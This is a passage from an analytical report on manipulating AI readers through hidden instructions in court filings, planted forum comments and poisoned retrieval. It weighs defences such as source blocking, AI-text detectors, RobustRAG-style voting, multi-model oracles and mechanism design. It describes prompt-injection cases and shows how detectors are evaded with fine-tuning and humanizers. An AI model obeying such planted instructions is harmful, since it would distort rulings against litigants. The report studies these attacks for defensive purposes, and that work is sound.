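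404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule, and it ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they raised a concern about credibility. This was one trial of one chatbot, with no clean copy of the motion for comparison, so it can't show whether the hidden text affected the ruling. But the answer suggests that a hidden instruction can count against the person who hid it.

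In the Brazilian case, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, fined two lawyers on May 12, 2026 for hiding an instruction in a worker's claim for severance pay, overtime and other sums. The instruction was for AI systems to contest the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the wording fits software that the defendant's lawyer might use to draft a reply. According to a translation Zeller quotes in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the court found that the lawyers had meant to influence any AI system used by the defendant or the court itself.

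An attack on the opposing lawyer's AI assistant could change a ruling even if the judge never uses AI, because the judge would be reading a weaker defence. That did not happen here because the defendant never responded to the claim, so there was no defence to weaken. The worker won part of the claim by default.

Accounts differ on who found the instruction. The *Nota Técnica* (2026) of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, repeats a regional labour court's announcement that Galileu, an AI tool used in the labour courts, detected the hidden text, alerted the judge and blocked the text from processing. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, credits the discovery to the court, which noticed something odd about the document. Both could be right, since the judge also checked the text. But one success doesn't show how many hidden instructions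 Galileu has missed. Sagin, who chairs a state bar association's committee on AI, adds that, judging by their public documentation, Brazilian courts rely mostly on human review and have few automatic filters.

The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250 (some $16,000). Hiding a sentence takes almost no effort, so if the fine were the only penalty, an attempt with a 50% chance of discovery would be profitable on average whenever it raised the chance of winning the full claim by more than five percentage points. The lawyers' prospects were worse than that, because lawyers seldom keep all of a client's winnings and the court also reported them to their bar association.

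Other people in Brazil seem to have tried the same thing. Within days of the Parauapebas ruling, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of the country's highest courts, announced that it had found hidden instructions in petitions filed with it. In June, the bar association in the state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer it was investigating over a similar allegation (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). The suspension was a precaution and does not prove that the lawyer did it.

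These cases show that some litigants and lawyers will risk punishment to influence AI readers. They don't involve public discourse, because nobody published anything for a search tool to find.

### A blog post and the French budget

In the French budget example, AI tools relied on public text, but nothing suggests that the jurist who wrote it, the well-known constitutional scholar Denys de Béchillon, meant to influence them. Charlotin put the question to several models in November 2026, in one case through Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers. Harvey gave de Béchillon's answer, that the Council of State is the right body to review a budget adopted by ordinance, and mentioned contrary views only later. Some models called the matter open, especially when Charlotin asked in French.

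Like De Béchillon's post, a rival post from December 2025 that argues for the Constitutional Council was free to read. The models cited it in most of Charlotin's attempts but rarely used it for more than background. A lawyer who saw that the answer linked to both sides might have missed that only one had shaped the conclusion.

One possible reason is that De Béchillon's post may have matched Charlotin's question more closely, judging by the two posts' web addresses. De Béchillon's address spells out, in French, the question of which judge should review a budget adopted by ordinance, which is nearly what Charlotin asked. The rival's address refers to ordinances under articles 47 and 47-1 of the constitution. Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models favour passages that address a question directly, and that tendency may have affected the answer here. De Béchillon's reputation or his post's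 position in the search results could also explain it, and Charlotin's informal trial can't separate these causes.

In a paper called *Adversarial Inputs*, Charlotin had described how a party to a dispute might exploit such a situation deliberately, by filling a data void with its own views and waiting for the other side's AI to retrieve them. As in Brazil, the target is the opponent's software. Suppose the weedkiller company published a confident article arguing that the deadline for suing had passed. If a claimant's lawyer asked an AI assistant about the deadline, got the company's view back and advised the client to settle cheaply, the tribunal would never hear the point argued. A closed record would not help, because the damage would occur before anyone filed anything.

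The tactic has older versions, as Charlotin acknowledges, and he suggests weighing three factors before calling a text manipulative.

The first is the author's interest in the outcome. A scholar writing about a question in the abstract differs from a lawyer with a pending case that depends on the answer. Authors can disclose such an interest, but Charlotin points out that disclosures are written for people and may not work as well on AI readers. A person who reads "the author advises the manufacturer" at the foot of an article will probably trust the article less, but an AI assistant might summarise the argument and leave out the disclosure.

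The second factor is timing, since a post written before a debate begins will have more influence than one that joins many others. The third is the author's status. Charlotin gives the example of a government department that publishes an FAQ or explanatory notes. If developers have trained models to give more weight to authoritative sources, these documents could sway an AI system toward the department's view.

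Only the first factor helps much in judging motive. De Béchillon has great authority and wrote when little else was freely available, so his post scores highly on status and timing, although there is no sign that he did anything wrong. Those two factors are more useful for judging how much influence a text may have, and a court might want to look more carefully at an influential text whatever its author intended.

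When Charlotin wrote, the government had not yet adopted a budget by ordinance, so there was no ruling to influence. De Béchillon may also be right about the law, in which case the models that repeated his conclusion gave the right answer, though for a poor reason.

### Threats over a missile report

Bettors on prediction markets have money at stake and a deadline, and they often know which source will decide the bet. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, west of Jerusalem. According to Common Dreams, he relied on rescue services and video of the explosion. Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and his report appeared to settle the bet in favour of those who had said yes.

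People who stood to lose began asking Fabian to change the story and say that Israel had intercepted the missile. Fabian recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that their messages turned into death threats. One sender threatened to spend at least $900,000 on "finishing" him if his report cost them that much.

The reported sums vary widely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the amount at stake at the end of March 10 at about $200,000, based on Polymarket trading data. NDTV reports more than $7 million in follow-up bets, and CTech's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter* gives a figure twice as large. The figures may cover different times and kinds of trade. If much of the money arrived after Fabian's report, people were betting more on how the market would treat the evidence than on the missile, which had already landed.

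There is no sign that Fabian changed his report. According to Particle.news' *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*, the Israeli army later confirmed that it had not intercepted the missile, Polymarket banned the accounts involved and the police opened an investigation. An investigation doesn't establish who sent the threats. NDTV reports that bettors disputed whether the strike counted under the market's rules. Polymarket normally sends disputed answers to a vote of UMA token holders, so people, not an AI system, would have made the final decision.

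Replacing those voters with an AI resolver would not have protected Fabian. A resolver that gave more weight to trustworthy sources would have made his report even more valuable to the bettors. If he had given in, his altered story would have appeared under a real byline in an established newspaper, so a test for fake accounts would not have caught it.

### A false advance on the map

In the map case, someone did alter the evidence. Polymarket offered a bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by mid-November 2025. Bettors wagered $1.3 million, according to investingLive (2025). The bet's outcome depended on an online map of the front line by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank.

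404 Media reports that the map showed Russia taking the town shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15, the bet then resolved, and the advance later disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft says there was no indication that Russian troops had advanced. As far as anyone has reported, the winners kept their money.

Two days later, ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an unauthorised edit, said it had removed the edit, and apologised. Its statement did not mention gambling. It dated the edit to the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time. But 404 Media's time of 10:48 UTC on November 15 was 5:48 a.m. in Washington, so its account puts the false advance on the map at least half a day earlier than ISW's does. The discrepancy matters because the suspicion that someone made the edit to win the bet rests largely on timing.

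Responsible Statecraft describes the edit as an apparent intervention by a member of ISW's staff, and investingLive reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its staff page. Neither report proves that the researcher made the edit, had placed a bet or had taken money from someone who had. It is well established only that the map was wrong, that ISW had not approved the change, and that the bet paid out on a capture that the map soon stopped showing.

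The rules of a similar bet, on whether Russia would take all of Myrnohrad by November 30, help explain how a short-lived edit could be enough. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, ISW's map was the main source, and a second map could be used if ISW's became unavailable. A map that was online but wrong would not trigger that fallback. Under another rule, the result would stand if Russia captured the town and then lost it. Whoever wrote that rule was presumably thinking of a Ukrainian counter-attack, but someone applying it mechanically could treat a corrected map the same way.

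InvestingLive attributes the payout to a smart contract, a program that transfers money automatically once it receives the result. There is no sign that an AI system read the map or chose the answer. An AI resolver with the same rules would probably have made the same mistake, unless it was allowed to compare the map with other reports.

This is the closest known case to the full chain. It had a plausible motive, a false public source and a decision about real money that appears to have followed from it. But it had no AI reader, and somebody falsified a statement of fact from a trusted institution, whereas a planted-opinion campaign would imitate a crowd. For a bettor, one trusted source may be the easier target. A bet on the temperature in Paris could have the same weakness if it depended on a single sensor. Someone could win by warming the sensor, without publishing anything, and a resolver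 that read the official figure correctly would still pay the wrong people.

The weedkiller tribunal has no single source equivalent to the map, so the company would have to influence a summary drawn from many pages. In a data void, there may be only one or two pages to summarize, which would make the dispute more like the bet.

### Why a campaign might go unseen

Hidden instructions are unusually easy to prove once someone looks for them, because they stay in the filed document. Sagin notes that Brazil's national archive of court records held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023. Hidden words show up in plain text, so an auditor could search those files for them years after a ruling.

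A planted comment doesn't look unusual, even to someone who finds it. If the weedkiller company's agency deleted it after the ruling, nobody could reconstruct what had influenced the summary unless the tribunal had saved the pages its assistant read. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) warns that a summary can look impartial even though a hidden instruction has distorted it. A summary distorted by a forum comment can surely look impartial too, and the comment contains no instruction for a filter to catch.

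The people best placed to complain about a campaign may not know it happened. In the New Jersey securities case, errors in the opinion exposed the intern's use of ChatGPT. If the opinion had instead drawn on a real comment from a real forum, the defendants' lawyers would have had no such error to report. The party that benefits from a campaign also has good reason to stay quiet about it.

Even the losing side may not know that the campaign caused its loss. If planted comments raise the company's chance of winning by two percentage points in each of 400 claims, they change about eight results. The claimants' lawyers would see the company win slightly more often than expected, but that also happens by chance, and nobody could tell which claimants lost because of the comments.

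Exposure can also take a long time. Monsanto's emails about the glyphosate review became public 17 years after the review appeared, and only because people were suing the company. AI systems that search the web and write reports have been in wide use for only a few years, so a campaign that will eventually be exposed may still be hidden.

The lack of publicly known campaigns does little to show that no one has tried. If each campaign independently has a chance p of becoming public by now, the chance that none of N campaigns has become public is (1 − p)ᴺ.

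| Campaigns so far | None public if p is 1% | None public if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

If each campaign had a 5% chance of exposure, the lack of reports would be good evidence against a hundred campaigns but poor evidence against ten. If ten campaigns and none had seemed equally likely at first, the lack of reports would raise the probability of none from 50% to about 63%. If the chance of exposure were 1%, even a hundred campaigns could easily have escaped notice. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, and it probably differs a lot between a careless litigant and a professional agency.

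By the same calculation, a lack of reports is evidence against such campaigns, however weak, because reports are more likely if campaigns exist. It doesn't support the view that the campaigns are well hidden. Few people may have tried, for ordinary reasons. Many tribunals decide on a closed record, and litigants often don't know which AI system a decision-maker uses, if any. The company's lawyers may also prefer to spend the money on an expert witness, whom the tribunal will definitely hear.

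## Can filtering and aggregation remove planted text?

If people often fail to notice a campaign, the software would have to resist it without their help. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts the defences by whether they act while the software searches or ranks results, while the model writes its answer, or afterwards, when an investigator traces a bad answer to its source.

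### Blocking and screening sources

The bluntest defence is to block the assistant from sites where the public can write. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM on all 176 of their questions. They blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, so text planted there could no longer reach the assistant.

A scoring model rated the reports 4.26 out of 5 on average for qualities such as coverage and depth, barely down from 4.30. Co-STORM did not search more to make up for the missing pages, so it worked from 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. The team concludes that blocking lowers quality, and warns that its ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes. A fluent report on gardeners' experiences could therefore score well without including any gardener's account.

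The blocklist also would not have stopped the weedkiller company, because the contented gardener posted on a gardening forum, which is not one of the eight sites. A longer list would work until the agency moved to a site not on it, and a list long enough to stop every such move would exclude nearly everyone who has used the product.

A gentler approach is to have a language model check each retrieved passage for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 7–11% to the number of model calls if it covered only user-generated pages, and 33–61% if it covered every page. A tribunal could handle the extra calls, but the team did not measure how much planted text the check would catch. A small specialised classifier would need less compute, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on, and it would sometimes discard genuine comments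 that mention a brand.

Zhang and colleagues tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. These filters easily catch some older attacks, which used computer-generated gibberish. They then compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones of the same length. The planted text made snippets less surprising, so the filter would have removed text from real Reddit users and kept the advertisements.

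Reversing the filter would not help much. The best of three such measures had a 67.5% chance of rating a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine text (an AUROC of 0.675), compared with 50% for guessing. A campaigner who learned that the filter penalised smooth writing could also write less smoothly.

The final chance to detect planted text is in the finished report. The team compared each manipulated report with the one the same agent had written on the same question without planted text. For Co-STORM, these pairs scored 0.86 on a measure of similar meaning, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72. The higher score is unsurprising because a manipulated report is mostly the ordinary report with a sentence or two added. A real tribunal would also have no clean version for comparison.

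### Detecting machine-written posts

The agency would probably use a language model to write its forty comments, and fine-tuning the model can make its text harder to detect. Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on 505,159 generated posts in the style of X, on eleven controversial topics such as climate change. A detector trained on posts by GPT-4o distinguished them from human posts 99.9% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 real tweets, a new detector trained on its output was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning the models they tested cost between three cents and $26 each.

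Even 71.6% overstates what a defender could normally achieve, because the defender would not normally have the campaigner's private model to train on. GPTZero, a commercial detector used as sold, fell from 94.5% to 49.4% on the same two sets of posts. Human readers were right about the fine-tuned model's posts 53.9% of the time.

False positives matter more when fakes are rare. Suppose a forum has 960 genuine comments and 40 fake ones, and a moderator uses the detector with 71.6% accuracy. If it misclassifies genuine and fake comments at the same rate, it flags about 29 of the fakes and 273 genuine comments. Deleting every flagged comment would remove more than nine genuine comments for every fake.

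Short posts are hard to classify, and Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer ones, such as Reddit. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, based on those users' earlier messages. Detectors trained on the imitations reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on imitations they had not seen. On posts from real Twitter bots they reached only about 0.72, although existing detectors did worse, at 0.54 to 0.62. The 0.72 figure is the better estimate of how detectors would perform against an agency whose methods are unknown. Even that may be too high, because those bots were discovered through messages that gave them away, and a professional agency would presumably be more careful.

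Commercial "humanizers" rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two leading detectors missed more than 96% of AI-rewritten academic abstracts after a humanizer had processed them. They flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of the original abstracts, though some of their authors may also have used AI. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), which used federal agency texts, only one of five detectors had an AUROC above 0.8 in separating human writing from rewrites by current models.

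Small changes to human writing can also make detectors flag it as AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) adjusted nine detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of human documents. After the documents were paraphrased, three detectors flagged 14% to 20% of them. Invisible characters raised the rate for Binoculars, a popular detector, to 62%. A tribunal's software might therefore discard a genuine complaint that the claimant had polished with a rewriting tool.

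Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show which posts were planted. The forty real gardeners the agency paid could write every word themselves, while an honest gardener with poor English might ask a chatbot for help. Dawkins and colleagues advise combining text with other evidence, such as how often an account posts and whether a group of accounts acts together. The forum's operator has much of that information, but a research assistant that reads the thread usually has only the text.

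### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach is to assume that some planted text will get through and to limit its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RobustRAG. Ordinary retrieval shows the model all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG instead has the model answer the question separately from each passage (or small group of passages) and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the individual answer that draws on it.

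The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose the software retrieves ten passages, eight supporting answer A and two supporting answer B. A campaigner who wants B to win replaces some of the passages that support A.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | A wins |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | A wins |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | A wins |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
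| 4 | 4 | 6 | B wins |

Each replacement takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so A's lead shrinks by two. If A leads by L votes, it is certain to stay ahead as long as fewer than L ÷ 2 passages are replaced. Here L is 6, so A is certain to stay ahead after two replacements but not after three. Because each passage gets only one vote, however well it is written, the guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the campaigner knows exactly how the defence works.

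Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from only the common keywords. Another version has the model read each passage separately and adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next token.

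Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with one malicious passage in ten. On 100 short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, the small model Mistral-7B with ordinary retrieval was right 69% of the time without an attack, and an attack like PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer 80% of the time. With the keyword method, accuracy without an attack was 71%, and the attack succeeded 15% of the time. The guarantee covered only 38% of the questions. For these, the researchers could prove that no single malicious passage, however written, would produce a wrong answer.

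RobustRAG took about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It also did worse at writing longer texts, which matters for a tribunal that wants a two-page summary. Mistral's biographies of well-known people scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval, but 71.2 with one version of RobustRAG and 64.8 with another.

The guarantee weakens as the number of malicious passages grows, and disappears when they make up five of the ten. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying on those passages could not find the right answer. In the main PoisonedRAG test, where nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, a vote would return the attacker's answer despite any honest text that remained. The same could happen in a data void, and the weedkiller brand is nearly one.

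Much also depends on what the software counts as a passage. The agency's forty comments get up to forty votes if each comment is a passage, but share a single vote if a whole forum thread is one passage. Under the stricter thread rule, a campaigner could still spread the comments over more threads and sites, though this would cost more.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to web search. It also gets a separate answer from each document, then uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The answering model then reads those documents in full, so less information is lost than with keywords. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, or fewer than half if the contradiction check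 never makes a mistake. The newer *PRA-RAG* (2026) tests its defence against a similar share of malicious text. By default, it poisons 20% of the retrieved texts, rounded down, which is one text in eight.

Neither of Shen and colleagues' safeguards is well suited to catching the contented gardener's comment. Ranking helps because it is hard to get a new malicious page to the top of the search results, but a comment added to a popular thread appears wherever the thread already ranks. The contradiction check may also miss the comment, because one person's report of fifteen years without a cough doesn't contradict another's report of damaged lungs.

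These defences were also built for questions with a correct answer. Xiang and colleagues could count errors because they had an answer sheet, but there isn't one for what gardeners think of the weedkiller. If eight threads are favourable and two describe coughs, a majority vote returns a favourable verdict, while an accurate summary would report both. The two threads may even matter more, since a product that injures one user in fifty is dangerous even if most users are content.

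A vote cannot distinguish an honest minority from a planted one, and with astroturfing the majority itself may be planted. Detecting that published opinion had been distorted would require knowing what gardeners really think, which is what the software is searching the web to find out.

### Asking several models

A tribunal could put the same question to several models in the hope that they would not all make the same mistake. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this approach on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Three models from different companies each answered yes or no and gave a confidence level.

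| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate, then vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got only twelve more questions right than the best single model. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made errors independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But the models tended to fail on the same questions, with error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

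In the debate, each model read the other two's reasoning and could then change its answer. By Kota's count, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers cannot lower accuracy by seven points, so Kota's explanation for the poor result, that confident models talked others out of correct answers, seems to account for little of it. Given these counts, the models must already have been five to seven points less accurate before they read each other's reasoning than they were in the single-model tests. Something else in the debate's set-up, perhaps the prompts, was probably responsible.

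All three models received the same packet of up to ten web sources, so a planted article in the packet would reach every model. Kota used a shared packet to compare the models' reasoning rather than their searching, and did not test any attack. One error shows how a shared packet can lead all three models to the same wrong answer. The question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no.

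Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. They were unanimous and highly confident on 47% of the questions, and right on 97.87% of those. Kota proposes settling these questions automatically and sending the rest to people. That is sensible for accidental errors, but a planted story that convinced all three models would produce the same confident agreement, so the question would skip human review.

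Giving each model its own search would help if the searches found different pages, but in the Cornell Tech results, two of the agents kept returning to many of the same threads.

### Limiting the assistant to curated sources

The tribunal could instead let its assistant read only a library that outsiders cannot edit. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tested something like this using the European Court of Human Rights' published guide to its case law on freedom of assembly. Seven models, given different amounts of help from the guide, read short summaries of the facts in 13 recent cases and predicted whether the court had found a violation.

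| What the model received besides the facts | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9% |
| An outline of the court's legal test | 74.9% |
| Relevant passages from the guide | 80.2% |
| A structured map of the guide's concepts and cases | 87.2% |
| Passages and map together | 90.1% |
| Passages and map, first organised into a plan for the analysis | 95.6% |

Giving the models the court's own material made a clear difference, but telling them how the court reasons did not. The benefit varied, and for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting, agreement with the court fell from 85% without help to 54% with the passages alone.

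The sample is only thirteen cases, so each one counts for nearly eight percentage points. Some of the models may also have seen the rulings in training. Engel and colleagues included two older models to rule this out, but GPT-5 prepared the plans that those models received in the best-performing design. GPT-5's training data was recent enough to include some of the rulings, so hints about the outcomes could have ended up in the plans, even though these were supposed to contain no predictions.

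Engel and colleagues expect lawyers to write submissions that trigger favourable responses from AI, and present legal doctrine as a possible restraint. Their experiment measured the models' agreement with the court. It did not test resistance to manipulation, because it gave the models neutral summaries prepared by the court's staff. A model that follows the guide closely might be less affected by a slanted brief, or a slanted account of the facts might sway it just as easily.

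A library like this shuts out planted legal commentary. An assistant that could read only statutes, judgments and an official guide would never see a company's blog post about the deadline for suing. But the tribunal could not learn from the library what happened to people who used the weedkiller, because courts don't publish guides on that subject.

Someone also has to choose what goes into a curated collection, and campaigners can tailor their text to whatever standard the curators use. A rule admitting only peer-reviewed science would keep out the contented gardener, but it would have let in the glyphosate review for the 25 years before the journal retracted it.

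## Which rules would make manipulation unprofitable?

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a process so that self-interested participants do best by behaving as the designer wants. It addresses the incentives of the people who plant text, whereas filters and curated libraries are meant to keep that text away from the assistant. The tribunal would want rules under which the weedkiller company expects to lose money on its campaign, because its comments affect the decision less, cost more to post or carry a greater risk.

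### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

The tribunal could give online opinion less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows how much less. Its model covers anyone who estimates a hidden quality from data that others can manipulate, such as a shopping site that ranks products by their reviews.

Suppose the tribunal wants to know how well people tolerate a weedkiller, and its assistant scores the forum on how favourable the comments are.

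forum score = truth + gaming

gaming = b × skill

Here b is the weight the tribunal gives the score, and skill is how able and willing the company is to manipulate it. Gaming rises with b because a company has more reason to influence a forum that matters. Truth and skill vary independently from one company to another, each with a variance of 1, and the tribunal subtracts the average amount of gaming. Its estimate is b times what remains. The average squared error is then

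(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the loss from ignoring part of the truth. The second is the loss from gaming, which grows quickly with b because b increases both how hard the company games the forum and how much the tribunal relies on the result.

A tribunal that trusted the forum completely (b = 1) would have an error of 1, no better than if it ignored the forum. It might then see in the data that half the variation came from gaming, and cut the weight to 0.5. Companies would game less, the forum would become more reliable, and the tribunal would raise the weight to 0.8. These swings would shrink until the weight settled at about 0.68, where the error is 0.318. If the tribunal could commit to a weight in advance, it could reduce the error to 0.289 by choosing about 0.59.

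Some of the error comes from manipulation that has distorted the evidence, and the rest comes from giving that evidence the wrong weight.

| Weight | Error from spoiled evidence | Error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the forum as it stands, so lowering it slightly does the tribunal almost no harm. A lower weight also gives every company less reason to manipulate the forum, which immediately improves the evidence. That gain is larger than the loss until the weight reaches 0.59.

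The promise is hard to keep. Once companies have responded to a weight of 0.59, the forum is less manipulated, and the best weight for the evidence now before the tribunal is 0.74. If the tribunal uses 0.74, it makes a better decision in that case, but the next company will expect the higher weight too.

The rule also assumes that companies are responding to this particular tribunal. Frankel and Kartik note that when many institutions use the same data, as colleges use test scores, each does best by using the data fully, so all of them end up at the less accurate weight. Much of the praise on a gardening forum is probably aimed at shoppers. If only the tribunal gave it less weight, the praise would still be posted and the tribunal would only lose information. Underweighting works better against comments written to influence the tribunal.

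The exact figures depend on the example. If every company inflated its score by the same amount, the tribunal could subtract that amount and lose nothing, so the damage comes from differences in how skilled companies are at inflating their scores. Companies that cheat on reviews may also make worse products, which would change the best weight.

Honest gardeners are worse off, because their real complaints lose weight along with the fake praise. This hurts claimants who have little evidence beyond shared experience more than it hurts a company with toxicologists. Frankel and Kartik suggest discounting evidence most heavily where it is easiest to manipulate, so the claimants' lung scans would count for relatively more.

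### Setting a bar that fakers can't afford to reach

Many systems give a yes or no instead of a sliding weight. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models these as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who reads the rule and can alter their own data at a cost. In the paper's example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

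A Contestant will pay for changes only if they cost less than acceptance is worth, so the Jury can raise its threshold to account for them. Suppose an online marketplace wants to put a "trusted" label on weedkillers with at least 50 genuine favourable reviews. The label is worth $500 to a seller and a fake review costs $25, so a seller will buy at most 19, because 20 would cost the full $500. The marketplace therefore requires 69 favourable reviews, which only sellers with at least 50 genuine ones can reach at a profit.

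The right products get the label, but a seller with 50 genuine reviews has to cheat to get it, and one who refuses goes without. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this problem as the social burden, the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. For the seller with 50 reviews, that cost is $475. The paper shows that rules that better resist gaming impose a larger burden, and that the burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups, for whom changing their data may cost more.

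Setting the bar also requires knowing what a fake costs. At five cents, the price of the cheapest fake comments, the same seller could afford nearly 10,000 fakes, and hardly any honest seller could reach a bar high enough to account for them.

Hardt and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess about costs matters, using 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can change a post's length at little cost but loses money by removing a web link, since the link is often the point of the spam. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the true costs differed from their assumptions and there was little gaming. However, they calculated how spammers would respond rather than observing real ones. They also proved that for some kinds of cost, finding a nearly ideal rule is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient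 method and doubt that one exists.

The agency's comments have a similar weak point. The agency can easily vary their length and tone, but they have to praise the weedkiller. Unfortunately, a rule that penalised praise would also penalise satisfied gardeners.

A marketplace could keep its rule secret instead. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this reliable, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Brand-tracking services already on sale would help outsiders do this. Another option is to let the system decline to decide. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of increasingly demanding tests, each of which can withhold a verdict when its confidence is low. The model distinguishes gaming from real improvement, which for the company would mean making a safer weedkiller.

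### One person with forty names

One person can manipulate a rule that counts people by using many names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. Majority rule fails this test, because a person who is outvoted two to one can invent two more voters. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, explain that the best false-name-proof rule for two options is hardly better than chance. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins. Otherwise a coin toss decides, even if the vote is 100 to 1, so a single planted comment could leave the decision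 to chance when a hundred gardeners agree.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if voters can have any preferences, no deterministic voting rule can be false-name-proof while also treating the options equally and never making people worse off for voting.

These results assume that extra names are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found a better rule for cases where they cost something. When both options have some votes, it is

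chance that A wins = ½ + c × (votes for A − votes for B)

up to a maximum of 1. Here c is the cost of an extra vote divided by what winning is worth to the voter. An extra vote adds at most c to the chance of winning, so it never brings in more than it costs. In a very large electorate the lead is usually big enough for the majority to win outright.

The weedkiller dispute is much less suitable. If a fake comment costs $25 and winning is worth $2 million, c is 1/80,000. With 30 comments for the company and 10 against, the company's chance of winning would be 50.025%, and it would need a lead of 40,000 comments to be certain of winning. The rule is safe here because the comments have almost no effect on the decision.

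It also fails if people share the cost of an extra vote. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. An extra vote raises both supporters' chance of winning by 0.15, but each pays only half its cost. The 400 claimants, who share a law firm, could easily split costs this way. Wagman and Conitzer designed another rule that resists such groups, but it is far less accurate. With c at 0.1 and support for each option between a third and two-thirds, it picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

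A forum could instead try to limit how many names each person can use. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder's phone or computer can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website receives a different pseudonym. A forum could refuse the same person a second account, but neither the forum nor the issuer could tell whose account it was or connect it with the person's accounts elsewhere.

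The agency would then need forty people to run its forty gardeners, but it could still find them. If people charged $500 each to post a comment or lend their credentials, forty would cost $20,000, less than the $30,000 a year's campaign costs at one agency's starting price. A credential shows that a person exists, but the tribunal would be wrong to assume that the person's opinion is independent.

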